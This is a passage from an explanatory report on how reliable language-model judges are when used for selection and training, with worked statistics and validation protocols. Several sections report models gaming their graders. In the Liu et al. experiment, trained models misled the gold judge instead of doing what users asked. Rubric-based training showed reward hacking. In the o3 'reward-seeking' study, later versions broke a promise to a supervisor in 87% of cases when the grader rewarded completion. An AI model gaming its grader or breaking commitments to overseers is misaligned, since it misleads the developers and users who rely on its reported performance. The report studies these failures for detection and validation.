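The remaining 2.6 units are error. The average error across all the drafts is zero, so a check on randomly chosen drafts would not reveal overrating. Choosing the highest score favours drafts that the judge overrates, so a team that trusted the score would think quality had improved four times as much as it had.

The selection still helped. A random draft has an expected quality of 0 and a perfect judge's choice would average 1.77, so this judge recovers half of the possible improvement. With normal errors, the fraction recovered equals the correlation between scores and quality, however many drafts there are. Landesberg found a similar pattern in best-of-four selection, where the fraction each of five judges recovered roughly matched its correlation within prompts.

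Each extra draft brings a smaller gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the expected maximum of N standard normal draws approaches √(2 log N), which grows very slowly. But if errors are independent and normally distributed, more drafts never make the choice worse.

### Rare large errors

Other kinds of error can remove the gain completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also treats a score as quality plus error, and works out the expected quality of texts whose scores exceed a very high threshold. That expected quality depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve.

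If the judge's error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of selected texts keeps rising with the score threshold. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and quality is not, expected quality eventually falls back to the average for unselected texts. This happens because exceptional errors are then much more common than exceptional quality, so nearly every extreme score comes from an error that is unrelated to how good the text is.

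For example, suppose that one draft in 1,000 contains something that makes the same judge add a huge amount to the score. These amounts vary so widely that quality doesn't affect which of several such drafts wins.

| Number of drafts | Expected quality, normal errors only | Chance that a hugely overrated draft wins | Expected quality with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.4% | 0.51 |
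| 16 | 0.88 | 1.6% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 10% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 63% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A validation set of 200 drafts has an 82% chance of containing none of the overrated ones, and a single one would barely change the AUC. The two judges would therefore look the same in a known-groups test.

A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can only make errors of limited size, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounded scores prevent the extreme result in their theorems. But a worthless text that reliably gets a 10 would still beat a good one that gets an 8. Kwa and colleagues also sampled scores from two real reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but their favourable result requires errors to be independent of quality, and they suspect that real errors are not.

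Picking the highest-scoring draft can also fail when scores are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers average 3 with an SD of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with an SD of 3. The AUC is 0.83, so the judge comfortably passes validation. But a wrong answer has about a 1 in 100 chance of scoring above 7, while a right answer has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance. With enough drafts, the highest-scoring one will almost always be wrong.

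### How training differs from selection

Selection can only choose among texts the model already writes. With 16 drafts, any text is at most 16 times as likely to be the final output as to be a single draft, so a flaw found in one draft in a million will appear in at most 16 outputs in a million.

Training has no such limit, because each round changes the model that writes the next round's texts. After hundreds of rounds, the model may routinely write texts that it would almost never have written at the start, and a validation set collected before training would not contain them.

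*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. The noise largely cancels out over many rounds of training, as it does in averages over many prompts, but the bias does not, so training reinforces whatever features the bias favours. Low edit sensitivity allows this, because training does not penalise exaggeration that leaves the judge's score unchanged.

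Evidence that a judge is good at selecting outputs is not enough to show that it will be good for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N selection, yet can do worse in training than a less accurate one. One reason is that a model in training learns little from scores that are nearly equal, even if they are in the right order.

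### Two curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold scores.

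The proxy scores kept climbing, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

selection: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the starting model's. The constants a and b differ between proxies and between methods. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is the strength of the later decline.

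For selection among n drafts, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which takes about 150 drafts, and falls to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and falls to zero when d is about 2.7 times as large.

Gao and colleagues chose the selection formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training labels gave better gold scores. Penalising KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping early.

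Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the decline, because with such error gold scores would always rise with proxy scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to outputs that drift away from the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout that data but stop improving at some greater length.

The models were small by 2026 standards, and the gold standard was itself a reward model, so the fitted constants are of little use for today's judges. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same shape as the reinforcement learning one also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

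### Training against judges and rubrics

Recent experiments show that a judge's agreement with a reference on ordinary outputs can poorly predict what happens when models are trained against that judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the model gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained other models against those smaller judges. In the table, an agreement score of 100 is perfect. "Imitated reasoning" means that the judge also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning.

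| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Trained models' final scores from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Models trained with the judge that had the highest agreement scored badly with the gold judge, while models trained with one that had the lowest agreement scored well. Nearly all the models eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge they were trained with.

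The high gold scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from one of these models and found that it consistently failed to do what users had asked and had instead learned to mislead the gold judge. Rewriting the judge's instructions to guard against this did not help. The 8B model also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark, where it won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The models trained from two other starting points did less well on that benchmark.

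Many studies look for this kind of failure by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a widening gap is informative because a judge that is always too generous by the same amount would raise every score equally, so its generosity could not explain one judge's scores rising while the other's fall. The check can only detect errors that the stronger judge does not share. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, both judges' scores rose as the responses became useless.

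*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 83% of medical criteria, and the stronger judge on about 92%. For the criteria that each judge newly marked as met during training, the researchers calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%, even though that judge had agreed with the panel on about five criteria out of six before training. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

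The rubrics had a second problem, which a better judge did not solve. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the responses of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. Training had made the responses more complete, but also less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and only about 9% covered errors and other things to avoid. This imbalance plausibly caused the decline, but the study does not prove it, and no person compared the two sets of responses overall.

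*OPD Before RL* (2026) suggests how large the inflation can be. Responses from rubric training averaged 0.83 out of 1, but the average fell to 0.42 when a judge regraded them with instructions to give no credit for one kind of empty content. The stricter instructions may have lowered some scores unfairly, but that probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

### Safety judges on unfamiliar outputs

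Judges can also fail on outputs that nobody optimised against them, if those outputs differ enough from the validation set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers tuned on a small set of software projects until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set, it matched them 51.9% of the time. The developers had in effect optimised the judge against its own validation data.

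Safety researchers depend on judges to decide whether an attack has made a model give a harmful response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested four safety judges of a kind that had agreed closely with people in earlier validation. The responses came from four models and were elicited with five methods, ranging from plain harmful requests to automated attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge's AUC for responses from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

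The title somewhat overstates the result. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. Accuracy on all responses would be much higher. The attacks also cannot fully explain the low accuracy, because choosing flagged responses had already made the task hard. One judge was right about only 45% of flagged responses from Llama 3.1 8B to plain requests with no attack.

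Still, researchers count flagged responses when they report how often an attack works. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or about 22%. Some attacks try a request up to 10,000 times and count as successful if the judge flags any response. A judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless response in 1,000 would still flag about ten if all 10,000 were harmless. When Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms in one comparison, the attack that had seemed most successful became the least successful.

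### Models that side with their grader

Training against a judge could also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that instead of what its developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

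The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader by training two copies of it on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wanted honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy is more willing to be dishonest than the second, the model is following the grader more than the leadership.

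They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
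| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test under that belief would have made the late version look better.

The grader's influence also grew on average across 14 coding evaluations that measured harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks the model used. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the growth is unlikely to have come just from later versions learning the documents better. But the trend was mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations, and all the versions came from one training run. The documents also described an automated grader of code, not a language model judge of prose.

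If models treat judges in the same way, validation becomes harder, because a model's texts would depend on what it has learned about the judge. Texts collected before it learned the judge's preferences would be a poor guide to those it writes afterwards.

### When limited optimisation helps

Every judge is imperfect, but there is good evidence that training against one often works anyway. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge had a rubric for each research goal, taken from a published paper and hidden from the model in training.

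For 100 research goals, 25 machine learning experts compared plans a model wrote before and after training, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Training against a judge no stronger than the model itself had led to a real improvement, which comparisons between model judges cannot show. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on rubric scores also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so a judge's preferences cannot explain that gain.

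The training judge's scores for the research plans kept rising, but from about step 120 they began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Goel and colleagues used this comparison to choose the version from step 100 for their main results, so the experts never saw plans from later versions. Those plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training judge's scores.

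Some qualities may already have declined by step 100. The training judge rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less efficient. The experts agreed with Claude on a similar question, preferring the trained model's plan for feasibility only 36% of the time. Training can therefore make a plan sounder and raise its overall rating while making it harder to carry out.

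How long optimisation keeps helping depends on how quality varies among the texts that the judge rates highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves this for selection, where the judge chooses among several drafts. Each extra draft shifts the choice towards texts the judge rates highly. If quality rises with the judge's ranking up to some point and then falls, the expected quality of the chosen draft has a single peak as drafts are added, so once one more draft stops helping, no further draft will help. A team could therefore add drafts until an independent measure of quality stops rising. This rule can fail when quality is averaged over many prompts, because easy prompts may peak early and hard ones late.

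The strength of the judge matters in training too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge did best on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was still improving at the end of training.

Even an accurate rubric can stop distinguishing between responses during training. At one stage in *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer identify the best one. Developers can update the rubric as the model changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared responses during training and added criteria for newly noticed strengths and flaws, which improved benchmark results by up to 8 percentage points over fixed human-written rubrics.

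A known-groups test cannot show how many drafts a judge should choose among for the best result. Of the two invented judges, the one with normal errors still benefits from extra drafts at 10,000, while the one with rare huge errors does best with between 100 and 200.

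## Evidence that would support stronger claims

Ranking close competitors with a judge and optimising outputs against it both require evidence that a known-groups test cannot provide. Following Kane's approach, the table lists the three claims that the builders of the invented judge might make, with the main assumption behind each and a study that would test that assumption.

| Claim | What the builders must assume | Study that tests it | Result that would defeat it |
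|---|---|---|---|
| The judge separates experts' summaries from the older model's | The summaries are typical of each group | A known-groups test on new summaries | An AUC near 0.5 |
| The judge ranks two new models correctly | Any offset favouring the worse model is smaller than the true gap | Blinded experts compare the two models' summaries and rate enough from each to estimate the offsets | The judge reverses an order on which the experts clearly agree |
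| Scores stay valid under optimisation | The judge does not overrate the outputs that optimisation favours | Blinded experts compare outputs from before and after optimisation, repeatedly | Scores rise while the experts see no improvement |

Separation between the groups does not show why the experts score higher. To attribute their higher scores to accuracy, builders need a test in which the experts' summaries match the other group's in length and style.

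### Matching length and style

In the earlier example, 90% of the older model's summaries contained bullet points, compared with 20% of the experts'. Suppose the team collects one summary of each kind for each of 100 papers and keeps only the pairs in which both summaries have bullet points or neither does. About 26 pairs would remain. A judge that scored summaries only on whether they had bullet points would give both summaries in each remaining pair the same score, so its AUC would fall from 0.85 to 0.5.

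Losing three quarters of the pairs is wasteful, and matching on length would remove more. The team could instead have an editor put every summary into the same format at roughly the same length, then have someone else check that no facts changed. They could test the editing with surface-only predictors like those of Chen and colleagues. If the predictors could still pick out the experts' summaries, a judge that can't assess accuracy could too.

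Matching can also remove real differences in quality, such as the experts' concision, so the team should first decide which features count as quality.

### Several levels of quality

Matched groups can still be far apart in quality. To find the smallest difference the judge detects, the team could take accurate summaries written by experts and make versions with one, two and four factual errors, keeping length and style the same. Experts who had not seen the scores would confirm that each version was worse than the one before.

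Suppose each error lowers true quality by half a point, and the judge's scoring error has a standard deviation of 1, as before. The judge would prefer the accurate version to one with four errors 92% of the time, which matches its result in the original known-groups test. This would fall to 76% with two errors and 64% with one. A judge that responded only to style would stay near 50% however many errors there were.

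The team should report each level separately, because overall agreement can be high when serious faults are rare, even if the judge misses most of them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of judging on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. Human judges did not support the benchmark's label for 5.5% of the pairs, so approving every pair would have given about 94.5% agreement with them. A panel of language models reached 94.9% agreement, and a panel of three other people reached 91.9%. But the models caught only 11% of the pairs with unsupported labels, while the three people caught 46%.

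Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than errors models make naturally. Good results on graded levels make it more plausible that a judge can rank two new models, but the team still has to test the judge on those models.

### Expert rankings of the systems themselves

To test whether the judge can rank systems of similar quality, experts compare summaries of the same papers by two new models, A and B. The summaries appear in random order, without model names or formatting that would identify the model. The judge then compares the same summaries. A judge that picks at random would still order one pair of models correctly half the time, so the team should include several systems of similar quality, such as earlier versions of A and B.

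The team should check the final result it plans to report as well as the individual decisions behind it, because most of those decisions can be correct while the label that combines them is wrong (*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, 2026). If a judge is right on each of a rubric's 20 criteria 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the whole rubric right for only 36% of texts.

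The number of comparisons matters too. Suppose A's summary is truly better than B's for 55% of papers, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this lead with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of papers it needs is about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5))²

where w is the share of comparisons that A is expected to win according to the judge. A perfect judge has a w of 0.55, so n is about 780. Now suppose the judge picks the better summary 75% of the time, whichever model wrote it. Then

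w = 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.525

and n rises to about 3,100. A judge that is right 90% of the time needs about 1,200 comparisons, and one that is right 60% of the time needs about 19,600. Judges are cheap to run, so even the largest of these numbers may be affordable.

These figures are for a judge that errs equally often in both directions. If the judge is instead right 70% of the time when A is better and 80% when B is better, its overall accuracy is still about 75%, but A wins only 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 47.5% of comparisons, and B appears to be ahead. With 3,100 comparisons, the team would have about an 80% chance of finding a significant lead for the worse model, and more comparisons would raise that chance.

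Experts make mistakes too, so they also need more than 780 comparisons. The graders in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time, the rate expected if each were independently right about 82% of the time. Graders that accurate would need about 1,900 comparisons to detect the same lead. Each comparison takes over an hour, so the full set would take one person roughly a year.

Having three graders vote on each pair would cut the number of pairs needed to about 1,120 but raise the number of verdicts to almost 3,400. If summaries are easy to produce, the team can rank two models with fewer verdicts by using more pairs and one grader for each. Some pairs still need several graders so the team can tell how often experts disagree.

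A team that has collected all this evidence already knows which model is better and no longer needs the judge for that comparison. The expert study is worth doing only if the team reuses the judge, for instance on later versions of the same models, and the study becomes weaker evidence for the judge as those versions change.

### Estimating offsets

The reversed result in the example came from an offset in B's favour. To estimate offsets, the team takes the judge's average score for each producer, subtracts the blinded experts' average rating for the same producer, and compares the differences.

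*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports the necessary figures for two families of models. The judge gave outputs from GPT models an average of 3.85, while people gave them 3.52. For Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The judge therefore scored both families too high, GPT by 0.33 points and Claude by 0.16. The gap between the families was 0.29 points in the judge's ratings but only 0.12 in the human ratings. The other 0.17 points came from the judge overrating GPT models more than Claude models. Some of that difference may be chance, and three raters provided the human ratings, but a correlation between the judge's ratings and theirs would not have revealed it.

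Precise estimates need many ratings. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and the experts' rating has a standard deviation of 1 point across texts. Detecting a 0.1-point difference between two models' offsets, with the same 80% power as before, would take about 1,570 rated summaries from each model. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 63 from each. With 100 summaries per model, the number of essays Sunkavalli used for anchoring, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.14 points, which is larger than the gap between the invented new models.

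### Checks during optimisation

When a team uses a judge to select drafts, experts should examine the drafts it selects. An invented judge described earlier hugely overrated one draft in 1,000. A random sample of 30 drafts would have a 3% chance of including such a draft. If the judge instead picks the draft it rates highest out of 100 for each paper, about 10% of its picks will be hugely overrated, and 30 picks would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

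Training requires repeated checks because the model's outputs keep changing. The team could save the model every 50 steps and have each saved version summarise papers it did not see in training. Blinded experts would compare the new summaries with those from the starting model and the previous saved version. If the judge's scores kept rising after the experts stopped preferring the newer summaries, the team should go back to the last version the experts had found better.

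With 100 comparisons per check, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The experts would probably notice if their preference for the trained model fell from 70% to 50%, but not if it fell to 65%. Even if nothing has changed, five independent checks at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a surprising result is worth repeating with more comparisons before anyone abandons the training run.

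The experts should also rate each important quality separately. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts preferred the trained model's research plans overall but found them less feasible. A stronger judge could monitor training between the expert checks, though it may share the training judge's mistakes.

### What published protocols would catch

Four recent papers on judges recommend what to measure or report. Most of their recommendations cost much less than the expert studies described above.

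| Recommendations | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Agreement inflated by chance, unstable verdicts, a preference for one position | Offsets between producers, errors on optimised outputs |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels that surface cues predict, verdicts that ignore a change in meaning | Offsets between producers, poor choices among similar drafts |
| Zhu | A reliability figure that mostly reflects the set of texts, errors that run in one direction | Wrong rankings of close competitors, errors on optimised outputs |
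| Landesberg | Tied scores, poor choices among responses to one prompt | Harm from repeated optimisation |

Norman and colleagues call theirs the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. It has five steps:

1. Report agreement corrected for chance, and treat it as the main result.
2. Judge each pair in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Repeat the judgments at least three times.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
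5. If the repeated verdicts are almost identical, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

A team can do all this with public benchmarks and no new expert labels. Two kinds of benchmark give some protection against surface cues, since a judge that favours length might do fairly well on preferences but would probably do badly on correct answers. However, the protocol sets no minimum level of agreement, and with a position bias just under 0.10, answers in one position still win almost 60% of the time.

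Chen and colleagues want papers to report edit stability and edit sensitivity instead of agreement. They also ask for the score of the best surface-only predictor and a statement of how the researchers obtained each label. The statement takes one sentence, and readers usually cannot reconstruct the information without it. The edit measures need more work, and they suit only qualities that a small edit can clearly change. For example, removing "may" makes a claim stronger, but no comparable edit makes a summary slightly less interesting.

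Zhu proposes four reporting practices. A report should accompany any reliability figure with a description of the set of texts and the value that error-free verdicts would produce. It should not present the dependability coefficient, a reliability index, as accuracy. It should also give the rates at which the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects for each checklist item.

Only these error rates describe the judge directly. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of facts that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team would know which items to rewrite. Calculating the rates separately for each producer would also help reveal offsets, although Zhu does not ask for this.

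Landesberg recommends reporting at least the overall correlation, the correlation within prompts, recovery, and how often the judge picks the best response. This audit comes closest to testing a judge as a team would use it to select drafts, but it needs reference labels for several responses to each prompt. Landesberg does not cover repeated optimisation.

A team could follow all four sets of recommendations without having an expert look at any output from a model trained against the judge. The team would then have no direct evidence for the most demanding of the three claims.

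### Texts with more than one defensible rating

Most of these designs rely on expert labels, and experts disagree. Some disagreement comes from mistakes, and averaging several labels can reduce their effect. But sometimes more than one rating is reasonable, and then collecting more labels will not produce a single right answer.

Suppose experts must say whether each of 100 summaries overstates its findings. Sixty clearly do not, 20 clearly do, and either answer is defensible for the other 20. When in doubt, the experts answer "no". One judge does the same but gets 10 of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Another judge gets every clear case right but answers "yes" when in doubt, so it agrees 80% of the time. A team that chose by agreement would pick the first judge, even though only that judge made mistakes on clear cases.

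Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examined this problem with Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. They compared five judges by how often each would make the same decision as people about whether to allow a comment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with the usual single label for each comment. It was also the best judge if everyone who had answered "not toxic" considered that the only acceptable answer. When they assumed that 30% of those people would also have accepted "toxic", Mistral Small became the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed 34% worse.

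The 30% is an assumption, because the raters were allowed only one answer. To show that it was plausible, Guerdan and colleagues measured the same rate in the judges. It was 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 44% for Mistral Small, the two judges closest to the human ratings, but between 4% and 11% for the other three. The judges' rates are indirect evidence about people. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports a largest loss of 31%.

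The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters exactly when to use it. Alternatively, raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable. This takes more effort per text, but in the researchers' experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 texts worked almost as well as collecting the fuller ratings for every text.

The problem also affects prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels for a small part of a large set of texts to correct a judge's results on the whole set. The method could reduce the number of human labels the offset studies need when the judge and the experts mostly agree. But if the labelers have to choose between two reasonable answers, the correction will apply that arbitrary choice to the whole set.

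### Cost, and when a known-groups test is enough

Expert time is the main thing this evidence requires, so it makes sense to eliminate bad judges before asking for any. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe a six-stage procedure for this, which they tried on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The stages that don't use expert labels look for missing or constant scores, compare judges with one another, test for favouritism towards a model family, and check whether the choice of model depends on the judge. These stages uncovered cut-off responses from one model and showed that one judge was reporting invented facts that no other judge had found.

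DeShong and colleagues say that such checks cannot validate a judge, since several judges can share a mistake. They have proposed, but not carried out, a final stage in which a judge would pass if its agreement with experts was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. This rule is easier to pass with less data, because the wide margins of error in a small study can hide the difference between a poor judge and an expert. It would be safer to decide in advance how far the judge's agreement with experts may fall below the experts' agreement with each other, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger gap.

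A known-groups test can be enough, without further evidence, when a team will apply the judge to the same kinds of text, only needs it to make the same wide distinction, and does not optimise anything against it. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 summaries, of which 900 are like the experts' and 100 are like the older model's. With the cut-off at 6.5, the invented judge would flag about 84 of the weaker group and 143 of the stronger one. Rejecting all 227 automatically would be unfair to many good writers, but an editor who read only the flagged summaries would find most of the weaker group by reading less than a quarter of the total. Whether the judge had responded to accuracy or to style would matter little for this purpose, at least until the contributors learned what raised its scores.
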